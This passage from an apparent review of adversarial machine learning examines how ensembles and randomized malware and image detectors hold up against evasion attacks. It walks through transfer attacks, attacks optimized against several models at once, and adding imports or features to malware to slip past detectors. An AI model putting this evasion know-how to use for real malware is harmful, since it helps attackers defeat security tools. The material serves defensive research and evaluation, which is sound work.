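It is less certain that the gains come from dissimilar representations. To test this, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues paired an ordinary network with each of four differently trained ones, combining them first in a simple cascade and then by averaging their scores. One of the four caught 16.4% of malware after 25 changes when used alone. Paired with the ordinary network, it caught 22.2% in the cascade and 14.7% with averaging. But without the anomaly detector, the cascade labels an app malicious whenever either network scores it at 0.5 or more. The test therefore compares letting either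 network flag an app with averaging their scores, and averaging also produced less than half as many false positives.

The best result, 40.1%, came from the pair whose scores were least correlated on ordinary apps (0.82). However, the figures for another pair, with a correlation of 0.87, are inconsistent. Its cascade reportedly caught 82.2% of unmodified malware and one of its networks alone caught 84.2%, but a cascade in which either network can flag an app must catch at least as much as each network does alone. The two pairs' results may have been switched, in which case the best result would belong to the more similar pair.

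The correlations also describe ordinary apps, so they don't measure how often a sample that evades one network also evades the other. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues say a main limitation is the lack of a direct way to measure and optimize diversity.

They did not try an adaptive attack either. The competition used the same attack on every detector, and it only lowered the score each one returned. An attacker who knew about the cascade could train a substitute for each network and lower both scores together.

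### Selectively strengthened predictors

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, turn an existing detector into an ensemble by choosing features for each member. They rate every feature in two ways:

- Importance is how much the original detector's accuracy drops when the feature's values are shuffled among the inputs.
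- Robustness is how little the accuracy changes when the feature's values get some random noise.

A feature's resilience is the sum of its importance and robustness ratings, each scaled relative to the other features. Half of the members use the features with the highest resilience, a quarter use the most important ones and a quarter use the most robust. With d features and t members, member l gets l·d/t features, rounded up. Each member trains on data with added noise. For every input, this randomized detector picks a few members at random and adds up their predicted probabilities.

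The only test used 600 made-up inputs with 10 random features, labeled by whether their distance from zero was above or below the median. The ensemble had ten members, and about a third of them voted on each input. The attacker saw only labels and used the query method from *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*.

| Detector | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
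| Original SVM | 94.2% | 100% |
| Full system | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| Without random choice of members | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |

Evading the full system also took more queries than evading the SVM in 78% of cases. Feature selection made the biggest difference, while choosing members at random lowered the attack's success rate by only about three percentage points.

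The members are probably not very diverse. When two members use the same ranking, the larger one uses all of the smaller one's features, and the largest member uses all ten. A change to a highly ranked feature can therefore affect many members. The researchers measured neither disagreement nor transfer between members, so the experiment cannot show whether diversity caused the improvement.

This study did not include an adaptive attack. The query method finds the detector's boundary by binary search, so one inconsistent answer can send the search in the wrong direction. An attacker who knew about the randomness could repeat each query and use the most common answer. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their system on real data or compared it with other defenses designed to resist evasion.

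## Attacks that transfer across an ensemble

An attacker usually has to fool several members of an ensemble at once to evade it. This is easy when the members share weaknesses, because a sample built against one will often evade the others too. Even when they share few weaknesses, an attacker who knows the members can build a sample against all of them together. Researchers have broken many ensembles this way. Most were ensembles of image classifiers, which give an attacker more freedom than malware detectors do, but such attacks have also broken ensembles of malware detectors.

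### Why evasive samples transfer

Developers of malware detectors often use overlapping collections of malware, labels from the same antivirus products and similar features. Their detectors may therefore learn to treat the same signs as evidence that a program is harmless. An attacker who adds one of these signs to malware can lower the maliciousness score from every detector.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain the same effect through gradient alignment. For a small change to the input, the alignment between the substitute's gradient and the target's equals the fraction of a full-access attack's effect that a transfer attack achieves. If the alignment is 0.3, the transfer attack raises the target's loss 30% as much as a full-access attack would.

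The length of the target's gradient also matters because it limits the damage any small change can do, whichever substitute the attacker uses. Simpler models usually have shorter gradients than more complex models of the same type. A third factor is how much the substitute's loss varies with the sample of data used to train it. If it varies a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of that substitute that the target doesn't share.

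Demontis and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the substitutes on 5,900 images that had not been used to train the targets, and never queried the targets. Many attacks still transferred, and simple substitutes generally worked better than complex ones. Training the substitutes on only a fifth of the images made little difference. An attacker does need some knowledge of the detector, as the case for changing defenses assumes, but approximate knowledge can be enough.

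Transfer also depends on which changes the attacker can make. Small changes to the images were enough to fool random forests. One tree tested whether a pixel's value was above 0.002, and the attack raised that value from 0 to 0.028. Since the attacker could change nearly every pixel slightly, the attack was likely to affect every tree.

On Android malware, the attacker could only add features, at most 30 out of 5,000, and random forests held up much better. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the small number of changes, which were unlikely to affect all the trees. However, they attacked the forests only through substitutes, because their gradient method does not work on decision trees. A direct attack, such as the optimization method of Kantchelian and colleagues, might have succeeded more often.

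Surviving a transfer attack is generally weak evidence of robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

### How attackers use ensembles

Attackers can improve their chances by building a sample against several substitutes at once. With m substitutes, they look for the permitted change that maximizes a weighted sum of the losses:

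w₁ℓ₁(x′) + w₂ℓ₂(x′) + … + wₘℓₘ(x′)

A change that fools all the substitute models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model, so it has a better chance of fooling a detector the attacker has never seen. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, trace this idea to work on image classifiers by Liu and colleagues. They also report that Dong and colleagues compared three ways of combining the models and got the best results by averaging their raw scores before converting them to probabilities.

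Optimizing a sample against all the substitute models together can find changes that an attack on any one of them would miss. This goes further than Rashid and Such's black-box attack, which alters a sample until it evades one substitute and then uses the others to decide whether to submit it.

If the attacker has the ensemble's actual members, the same approach works on them directly, without relying on transfer. Against a veto vote, for example, the attacker can repeatedly lower whichever member's score is highest.

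Attackers can also combine several attack methods. Suppose one method gets 40% of malicious files past a detector, and another gets a different 40% past it. The detector catches 60% of the files when each method is tested alone, but only 20% when an attacker tries both. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and counting the most successful one for each input.

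### Three combinations of weak defenses

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defenses could add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked:

- Feature squeezing, by Xu, Evans and Qi, runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colors and a smoothed copy. It flags the image if the three outputs differ too much.
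- An ensemble by Abbasi and Gagné combines a general classifier with specialists that each handle only some of the classes. Low agreement suggests an attack.
- He and colleagues built the third combination from separate detectors by Gong, Metzen and Feinman and their colleagues. It uses a veto, so an image has to pass all three.

The first two look for disagreement, much like mutual agreement analysis for malware. Feature squeezing had distinguished normal from altered images with 99.74% accuracy when the attacker did not know about the defense.

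The table shows the average size of the changes that fooled the classifier without the defense and with it, measured as straight-line distance.

| Defense | Images | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Color photographs | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| General classifier and specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
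| Three detectors with a veto | Color photographs | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and on the specialists succeeded for every image. Feature squeezing uses a high disagreement score as a sign of attack, but the altered photographs had an average score of 0.168, lower than the originals' 0.225.

Combining defenses added little to the strongest part of feature squeezing. On digits, color reduction alone forced the attacker to make changes of 3.86. On photographs, the attack on color reduction alone needed changes of 0.945, more than the attack on the full system. This can happen because the search fooled the color-reduced copy partly by chance, so these figures are upper limits on the changes an attacker needs.

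To see why combining the three detectors did not produce a strong defense, He and colleagues attacked each one separately and tested the resulting images on the other two.

| Images built against | Also fooled Gong | Also fooled Metzen | Also fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector added almost nothing against images built to fool one of the other two detectors. Gong's and Metzen's detectors each stopped about half of the images built to fool the other. But this limited transfer did not make the ensemble hard to attack directly, since an attack on all three detectors at once needed changes only about 60% larger than an attack with no detector present.

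He et al. considered the defenses broken because the altered images still looked normal to people. That standard does not apply directly to malware, where an ensemble that forced attackers to make 60% to 80% more changes could still be worth running.

### Three ensembles that had passed earlier tests

By 2020, developers of new defenses against evasion usually tested them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defenses published at leading machine learning conferences, 12 of them for image classifiers, and found ways around all 13. Three of the defenses were ensembles, which they attacked with full access to the models on CIFAR-10 photographs.

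One was ADP, which spreads out the members' wrong answers and had kept 48.4% accuracy in its developers' ten-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack bit by bit:

1. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%.
2. Using 50 steps instead of ten reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%.
3. Running the attack three times on each image reduced it to 7%.
4. A different attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and moves back toward the original, reduced it to 5%. Repeating this attack on the remaining images brought it to 0%.

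Tramèr and colleagues attacked the networks that ADP's developers released, so differences in training cannot explain the low accuracy, although they might in the *TRS* study.

The second ensemble, by Verma and Swami, gives each class a binary code and trains each network to predict one bit of it. Its reported accuracy under attack was 57%, but the way it combined the networks' outputs caused numerical errors that made the gradients unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a version without the unnecessary calculations in that step and brought accuracy below 5%.

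The ensemble reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half its range. This result raised suspicion of a problem because such changes can turn any image a uniform gray, so a working attack should have done much better.

The third ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities and followed the gradient of the average for 100 steps, which reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5%. An attack on a majority vote only needs to fool two of the three networks, so averaging all three was not the best approach.

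None of these results depended on transfer from a substitute model. They show that a developer's own test may overestimate an ensemble's robustness, even if the developer tries to account for the defense. Tramèr and colleagues do not rule out that some version of the underlying ideas might help, but their attacks leave little evidence that these three ensembles were robust.

### Would more members help?

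Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, are more optimistic about combining weak defenses. Their ensembles draw on a collection of classifiers, each trained on images transformed in one way, such as by rotation, shifting or compression. They prepared 72 transformations for handwritten digits and 22 for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The ensemble either takes a vote among its members or averages their outputs.

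Adding members to the ensemble usually reduced its error rate against attacks built on an undefended model. Mixing different kinds of transformation generally worked better than using only rotations or only shifts. On CIFAR-100, the mixed ensembles' error rate was at least 20% lower than the next-best alternative's. In a separate test of transfer attacks, the defense reduced the transfer rate by an average of 25.82%.

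Those attacks did not target the ensemble itself. Meng and colleagues also attacked a majority vote with full knowledge of its members, but they used the fast gradient sign method, which normally changes an image in a single step. The ensemble's error rate was mostly 10% to 20% lower than the undefended model's, but no lower on the images with the smallest changes. Building each attack image took about five times as long.

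This was a weak attack, though adaptive in the sense that the attacker knew the defense. He and colleagues warn that one-step attacks can fail where multi-step attacks succeed, which also happened in the *TRS* experiments. ATHENA provides evidence that diverse transformations disrupt attacks built for another model, but it does not overturn the 2017 result, which came from a much stronger attack.

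### Six Android detectors and 26 attacks

A more promising argument for ensembles is that malware must keep working, which limits the changes an attacker can make. The Android experiment with random forests suggests that these limits can make a real difference.

To test how far this helps, Li and Li trained six neural-network detectors on two collections of Android apps, Drebin and the newer Androzoo, using 10,000 yes-or-no features. One was an ordinary network, three were single networks with different kinds of adversarial training, and two were ensembles with adversarial training. For one of the ensembles, they also trained the members on different attacks to make them more diverse.

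The 26 attacks included gradient-based methods, methods that imitate benign apps, standard code obfuscation, and transfer attacks. The attacker could add many features and hide some others by renaming parts of the app or encrypting text.

Li and Li also introduced mixtures of attacks, in which the attacker tries several methods on each malicious app, keeps the result that raises the detector's loss most, and starts again from there for up to five rounds. The strongest mixture includes a method that moves the app's features toward regions where benign apps are common.

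The table compares the two ensembles with the ordinary network and the single network whose adversarial training also combined several attacks. All figures except the false positive rates are detection rates for 800 malicious apps.

| Test | Ordinary network | Hardened network | Ensemble | Ensemble with diversity training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin: false positive rate | 0.3% | 3.7% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
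| Drebin: no attack | 96.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Drebin: imitating benign apps | 10.6% | 80.4% | 83.0% | 77.8% |
| Drebin: strongest mixture | 0.0% | 63.1% | 36.1% | 51.0% |
| Drebin: same mixture, transferred | 23.1% | 94.2% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Androzoo: false positive rate | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Androzoo: no attack | 97.8% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Androzoo: imitating benign apps | 0.0% | 22.9% | 48.9% | 46.3% |
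| Androzoo: strongest mixture | 0.6% | 19.1% | 36.5% | 30.1% |
| Androzoo: same mixture, transferred | 3.5% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 97.2% |

Adversarial training helped a lot, but using an ensemble had mixed results. On Drebin, the hardened network caught more malware than either ensemble under the strongest mixture. On Androzoo, the ensembles did better but raised about twice as many false alarms. A false positive rate of 4% or 5% would be far too high for many malware detection tasks.

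Both ensembles caught more than 93% of the malware when the attacker built samples against the other five detectors and transferred them, but at most 51% when the attacker targeted the ensembles directly. This supports the premise that the attacker's knowledge matters. However, the transfer results average over all five source models, including the ordinary network, so an attacker who chose the best source might do better.

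Li and Li conclude that ensembles improve robustness when their members are already robust enough, but the experiment does not establish this. In the table, the hardened network was far more robust on Drebin than on Androzoo, yet the ensembles did worse than that network on Drebin and better on Androzoo. This is only indirect evidence against the conclusion, because the hardened network was not a member of either ensemble.

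### The limits of averaging

Li and Li also support their conclusion with a theorem. Suppose an ensemble combines n networks with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. Let eᵢ be the average squared difference between member i's score and an ideal network's score on attack samples, and let cᵢⱼ be the average product of the errors of members i and j. The ensemble's error is then

E = Σ wᵢ²eᵢ + Σ wᵢwⱼcᵢⱼ

where the second sum covers all pairs of different members. Li and Li assume that cᵢⱼ is never negative, meaning that members tend to be wrong in the same direction. Leaving out the second sum can then only lower the result, so E ≥ Σ wᵢ²eᵢ. The weights that make this sum smallest are proportional to 1/eᵢ, which gives

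E ≥ 1 / (1/e₁ + … + 1/eₙ) ≥ e_min/n

where e_min is the error of the best member. Five members can therefore reduce the error to a fifth of the best member's at most.

This limits how much averaging can help but doesn't guarantee that it will. If five members have unrelated errors of 1 each, a simple average has an error of 0.2. If cᵢⱼ is 0.5 for every pair, the error is 0.6, and if the members make identical errors, it is still 1. The limit on the error also stays high when every member has a large error, which is the basis for the claim that an ensemble needs robust members.

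Li and Li checked their assumption by measuring how strongly the members' scores were correlated on attacked Drebin malware. In the plain ensemble, the average correlation was 0.40 when the attacker imitated benign apps and 0.18 under the strongest mixture, although the assumption did not hold for a few pairs. In the ensemble with diversity training, which trains members on different attacks, the averages were 0.56 and 0.39. That ensemble withstood the mixture better, even though its members' scores were no less alike.

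### Attacks on commercial antivirus products

Li and Li also submitted 800 altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs more than 70 antivirus products. They had altered the apps to evade their own ensemble with diversity training, so this was a transfer attack. Before the changes, only about 1% of the apps were flagged by fewer than 24 products. Afterward, most were flagged by fewer than 25. Detection by Kaspersky, ESET-NOD32 and F-Secure hardly changed, while McAfee, Comodo and Symantec missed many more. No app got past every product.

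But many of the altered apps may not have worked. Li and Li tested ten random ones in an emulator and excluded two whose original versions did not run either. Of the other eight, three ran, two installed but did not run, and three could not be installed. An app that evades detection but cannot run is useless to an attacker, so the experiment probably overstates the threat.

### Adding imports to Windows malware

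In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) attacked an ensemble that examines which operating system functions a Windows program imports. A program can import functions it never uses, so an attacker can add imports without removing any that the malware needs.

The ensemble has four members. A random forest and a logistic regression use the import list directly, and a second random forest and logistic regression use a neural network's 128-number summary of the list. The ensemble's output is a weighted average of their probabilities. The dataset had 3,799 programs, including 678 malicious ones and five categories of harmless software, such as office and security tools.

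The attacker knew the features and had suitable training data, but not the members' internal parameters. Because gradients do not pass through a random forest, Dautartas and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the whole ensemble. They used this substitute to train a second model that chooses which imports to add to each malicious program. The substitute learned from the ensemble's probabilities, not just its labels, so a real attacker would need similar information.

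| Imports added | Chosen by the trained model | Most common in the chosen harmless category | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

The table shows the share of malware that the ensemble still detected, averaged over 20 runs. Results varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points when the trained model chose 20 imports. Adding random imports had almost no effect, so the attack's success depended on which functions it added. An attacker without a substitute model could still reduce detection somewhat by copying imports common in harmless software.

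Dautartas and colleagues did not attack the members separately, so their results do not show whether the ensemble was harder to evade than a single detector. The four members were probably not very diverse. They all learned from the same programs and import lists, so every added import could affect all of them. Even in the test without an attack, the ensemble caught 87.9% of the malware, the same share as its best member.

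In their main experiment, Dautartas and colleagues changed only lists of features, but they also added 50 imports to each of ten real malware files, using a method meant to keep the programs working. On VirusTotal, the average number of products that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3 out of about 71. At least 12 products still flagged each file, so a defender who blocked anything flagged by five or more would have stopped all ten. But the attack had not targeted any of these products, and an attacker who optimized against several of them might evade more of them.

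## When choosing a detector at random helps

An attacker with full access to a fixed ensemble can keep changing a sample until the ensemble labels it benign, and the sample will then pass every time. A randomized detector removes that certainty by picking one member at random for each input. Even an attacker who knows all the members and their probabilities cannot predict which one will examine the sample. How much this helps depends mainly on how many members a single sample can evade and how many times the attacker can try.

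### The choice as a game

The defender picks member i with probability pᵢ, and the probabilities add up to 1. The attacker knows them and picks a sample x from those they can afford to build. The chance of detection is

D(p, x) = the sum of pᵢ over the members that catch x

The attacker will pick the sample with the lowest D, so the defender should choose the probabilities that make this lowest value as high as possible.

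Suppose there are n members, and the attacker can build a sample that evades any one of them but none that evades two. The attacker does best by targeting the member most likely to be chosen, so the chance of detection is 1 minus that member's probability of being chosen. The highest of n probabilities is at least 1/n, and it equals 1/n only when all of them are equal. The defender therefore does best by choosing uniformly, which detects the sample with probability 1 − 1/n. That is 50% for two members and 90% for ten, whereas any member used alone would catch nothing.

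If the attacker can make one sample that evades all n members, D is 0 whatever the selection probabilities are. If one sample can evade any k members the attacker chooses, but no more than k, the highest possible D is 1 − k/n.

A uniform mix is not always best. Suppose one sample evades detectors A and B, and another evades only C. If the defender picks each detector with equal probability, the attacker uses the first sample and is caught a third of the time. Picking C half the time raises this to 50%. A and B act as one detector here because the same sample evades both, so adding near-copies of a detector to a uniform mix can make evasion easier.

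### Random choice against a veto vote

A defender with two detectors could also run both and block anything either one flags. The table compares this veto vote with a 50/50 random choice, assuming each detector has a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Random choice | Veto vote |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of a sample that evades one member | 50% | 100% |
| Detection of a sample that evades both | 0% | 0% |
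| False positive rate | 1% | Up to 2% |
| Detectors run per input | 1 | 2 |

The veto's false positive rate is close to 2% if the two detectors flag mostly different benign files. In a batch of a million benign files and 100 attacks that each evade one detector, the veto catches about 50 more attacks than random choice but raises up to 10,000 more false alarms. At 200 extra false alarms per extra detection, the veto is worthwhile only if missing an attack is worse than raising 200 false alarms. If each detector's false positive rate were 0.01%, the veto would raise only about two extra false alarms per extra detection.

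The veto is therefore better when its members rarely raise false alarms or when a single missed attack would do serious harm. Random choice makes more sense when false alarms cause serious problems or when the defender can run only one detector per input. A defender could also make both members of the veto more lenient to bring the total false positive rate back to 1%, and might still catch more than half of the attacks.

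### When a fixed rule does as well

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any way of choosing at random among two-class detectors, some fixed weighted vote among the same detectors has equal or lower adversarial risk. Adversarial risk is the expected error rate when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input.

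The two-member case shows why this is true. If both members agree on an input, the random choice gives their common answer. If they disagree, the result is "malicious" half the time. A defender would get the same behavior by tossing a coin between a veto vote and unanimity, the rule that blocks an input only when both members flag it. The risk of the random choice is the average of the risks of these two rules, so at least one of them does at least as well as the random choice.

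The same argument works for a uniform choice among n members, which is equivalent to picking k from 1 to n at random and blocking the input if at least k members flag it. One of those n voting rules must do at least as well as their average.

Random choice can still help despite this result, because it runs only one member, while a voting rule has to run them all. The best rule also depends on how the defender weighs misses against false alarms. With the two detectors in the table, a defender who can accept at most 1% false positives would have to change the thresholds to use the veto, and unanimity would miss every sample that evades either member.

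The proof also covers only two classes. With more than two, choosing a classifier at random can do strictly better than any fixed classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples where randomization significantly lowers the best achievable risk, and identifies three conditions the data must meet for this to happen. That could matter for a model that sorts malware into families, but a detector that only separates malicious from benign has two classes.

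### Attackers who weigh the risk

Adversarial risk assumes that the attacker always makes the most harmful change within a fixed limit. But an attacker who pays for each change may decide that an uncertain attack isn't worth the cost. Biggio and colleagues' 2008 paper on randomization gives the example of a spammer who earns 5 from each delivered message, where evading a lenient filter costs 3 and evading a strict one costs 6.

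A spammer who knows that the lenient filter is running makes the cheaper change and gains 5 − 3 = 2. Trying to evade the strict filter would lose money. If the two filters are equally likely, the cheaper change succeeds half the time and loses 0.5 on average, while the more expensive one always succeeds but loses 1. The spammer therefore does best to leave the message unchanged, and either filter will block it.

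Choosing at random deters the spammer as well as running the strict filter all the time, with only half of that filter's additional false alarms. A fixed vote between the two filters could not do this, because it would behave like one filter or the other. But the advantage depends on what the spammer earns. At 7 per message, the more expensive change yields a profit of 1, so the spammer can profitably evade both filters every time.

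Biggio and colleagues tested the idea on SpamAssassin. They trained 100 sets of weights for the filter's tests, each on 1,000 randomly drawn emails, and assumed the defender was equally likely to use any of them. The spammer knew all 100 sets and could lower the score of any test, with a penalty equal to the reduction.

On 55,419 other emails, the filter missed 0.97% of unaltered spam. It missed 19.55% of spam when the spammer knew which weights were in use, and 11.21% when the spammer knew only the 100 possible sets of weights. The false positive rate averaged 0.69% in all three cases, compared with 0.15% for SpamAssassin's default weights.

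Hiding the choice nearly halved the missed spam, even though the spammer knew a lot about the defense. But the spammer had only one attempt per message and could not learn from the filter's answers. The test also does not distinguish between drawing new weights for every email and keeping one secret set for months.

Defenders can randomize a threshold in the same way. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a computer sends out too much data in a day. If the threshold is always 10 gigabytes, a thief will take just under 10. If the threshold is randomly set to 4 on slightly more than 60% of days and 10 on the rest, a thief who tries to take almost 10 succeeds less than 40% of the time and averages less than 4 a day. The thief does better by always taking just under 4. This limits the theft as much as a fixed threshold of 4 would, with fewer false alarms.

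In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Lisý and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using data from a network intrusion detector. Random thresholds forced a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks and substantially lowered the detector's expected loss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) finds that the defender must randomize, but only among a few simple rules that set a threshold on what the attacker would gain. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also arrives at a random choice among threshold rules.

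*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who change their own data to get a better decision, such as a loan approval. It gives conditions under which the best randomized classifier beats the best fixed one, and finds that the two need comparable amounts of training data. It also warns that existing regulations may limit the use of random decisions in some areas.

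All these results depend on the defender knowing what attackers want and how much they lose by evading detection. A defender who misjudges these may choose probabilities that do not deter any attackers.

### Ten decisions instead of one

Repeated decisions can help either the defender or the attacker. Suppose a piece of malware evades one of an ensemble's two members, and each decision uses a member chosen at random with equal probability. If the detector examines the running malware ten times and one alarm is enough to stop it, the malware goes undetected with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If an attacker can instead submit the file ten times and needs it to get through only once, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

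If the detection rate is q and the N decisions are independent, the malware in the first case survives with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, and the attacker in the second case succeeds at least once with probability 1 − qᴺ. Even when q is 99%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Repeated monitoring makes random choice behave increasingly like a veto vote, because each member is eventually chosen and one alarm is enough. False alarms also accumulate, so a harmless program that only one of the two members would flag has a 99.9% chance of raising an alarm within ten checks. Repeated submission instead makes random choice behave like unanimity, because the file passes as soon as it reaches a member that it evades.

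Defenders can limit the number of attempts by blocking a sender after the first detection. In the ten-attempt example, this reduces the attacker's chance of getting a file through from 99.9% to 50%. Blocking requires recognizing the same attacker again, which is difficult if the attacker can easily switch accounts or servers.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They tested it on randomized smoothing, an image defense that adds random noise to several copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They compared this defense with a fixed version that used the same noise every time. The random version was less robust against an attacker who kept submitting the same image, however many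 copies it used, including the 100 in the original design.

The researchers also tested whether randomness helped against an attacker with full access to the model. They made fixed versions of three randomized image defenses and attacked both the fixed and randomized versions. For smoothing, the two versions gave the same results once the defense used about five copies. For another defense, the results were nearly identical.

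The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise, 67% with the same noise every time and 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns. With three patterns, it was as accurate as with random noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise, not from randomness. That seems right, but accuracy fell to 67% when the noise never changed, so some variation did help against this attack.

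### How different the members must be

Adding a weak detector to a random mix can reduce protection, even if its weaknesses differ from those of the other detectors. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, worked out when two detectors are worth mixing.

They first considered how well an attacker could imitate the mix. Suppose the two detectors give different answers on a share Δ of ordinary inputs, and the defender uses the first with probability p. An attacker who fits a single model to an unlimited number of answers will still be wrong on a share

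Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

The error is largest when p is 50%, where it reaches Δ/2. Vorobeychik and Li trained two spam classifiers on separate parts of the feature set and chose between them at random. This made the attacker's model less accurate, but the benefit faded as the defender used more training data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

The best mix in their analysis depended on the type of attack. Against an attacker who builds a sample to evade one particular member, the defender should use each member half the time, even if one is more accurate. Against indiscriminate attacks that affect many inputs at once, always using the more accurate member is usually best.

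Vorobeychik and Li assume that a sample built to evade one of two detectors is caught by the other with probability Δ, the rate at which the two disagree on ordinary inputs. Choosing between them with equal probability therefore detects the sample with probability Δ/2. Accurate detectors rarely disagree on ordinary inputs, so under this assumption, more accurate detectors would make the random choice less effective.

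That conclusion depends on the false assumption that evasive samples are like ordinary inputs. For example, most of the images that fooled one DVERGE network did not fool another, so Δ may greatly understate the value of mixing two detectors.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, avoid this assumption by looking directly at failures under attack. Let η₁ and η₂ be the two members' error rates under attack, and let m be the share of inputs for which an attacker can fool either member but cannot fool both with the same change. Random choice beats the better member exactly when

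m > |η₁ − η₂|

The best mix is then always 50/50, with an error rate of (η₁ + η₂ − m)/2. Otherwise, the defender should always use the better member.

For example, suppose attacks succeed against one member on 30% of inputs and against the other on 40%. If m is 20%, an even mix reduces the error rate to 25%. If m is 5%, an even mix has an error rate of 32.5%, so the defender should use the first member alone. No mix of two members can reduce the error rate below half that of the weaker member. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that m is hard to make large in practice because evasive samples transfer well.

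The 2023 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extends this condition to any number of members. For each input, they take the total probability of all the members that an attacker could evade one at a time, and subtract the highest total probability of members that a single change can evade. They call the difference the "matching penny gap", after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The error rate of a mix is

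(average error rate of its members) − (average matching penny gap)

If three equally likely members can each be evaded, but no single change evades more than two of them, the gap is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A mix is never worse than its average member, but it beats its best member only if the gap is larger than the difference between its average and best members. Mixing is therefore most promising for detectors that are about equally strong and share few weaknesses.

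### Attacks that average over the randomness

Randomness can make an attack fail without making the detector more robust. In a gradient attack, each step may respond to a different random draw, so the steps can work against each other. Attackers usually solve this by estimating the average gradient over many draws and following that. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used this method, called expectation over transformation, against a defense that randomly resized each image and added a border.

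The developers of that defense had tested an attack that covered a small set of fixed sizes and borders, and it reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They thought an attack over many more combinations would be computationally impossible, but averaging over the random changes was enough to bypass the defense.

Averaging can also make a random mix look stronger than it is. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that a mix of classifiers can beat any fixed one if attackers are penalized for the changes they make. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) supports this with a proof that the game has a stable solution when the defender may randomize. Other researchers proved that a fixed two-class classifier can be optimal. These results are compatible because they assume different attackers and different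 sets of available classifiers. The proofs in favor of fixed classifiers allow practically any function, while a real defender can only choose among the models that training produces.

Pinot and colleagues trained one network to resist attacks and a second on the images that fooled the first. They chose between the two at random, using the first about 90% of the time. They tested such mixes with an attack that increased the average loss of the two networks.

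Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found a flaw in this test. Suppose that fooling member A requires moving the sample 1 unit right, fooling member B requires moving it 1 unit up, and the attacker can move it 1.2 units in total. The average gradient points diagonally, and following it moves the sample only 0.85 units in each direction, which fools neither member. Moving the sample straight right would fool A, so the attack would succeed half the time.

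Their alternative attack considers the members separately:

1. Start with the member that has the highest probability, and find the shortest change that should fool it.
2. Combine this change with those found so far, and keep the total within the limit.
3. Keep the result only if the chance of a correct answer does not rise.
4. Continue with the next member, and repeat the whole process for many small steps.

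On CIFAR-10, a mix trained with Pinot and colleagues' method was 61.1% accurate under the averaging attack, compared with 45.7% for a single network trained to resist attacks. The new attack reduced the mix's accuracy to 40.7%. The mix also did worse than the single network for each of the other four network designs tested. Restarting the averaging attack ten times did not reveal the problem, because a higher average loss does not necessarily mean that more members are wrong.

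The condition for two members helps explain the failure. An attacker could fool the second network on every image, so it was much weaker than the first. Testing different probabilities of choosing each network against the stronger attack showed that the defender would have done best by always using the first.

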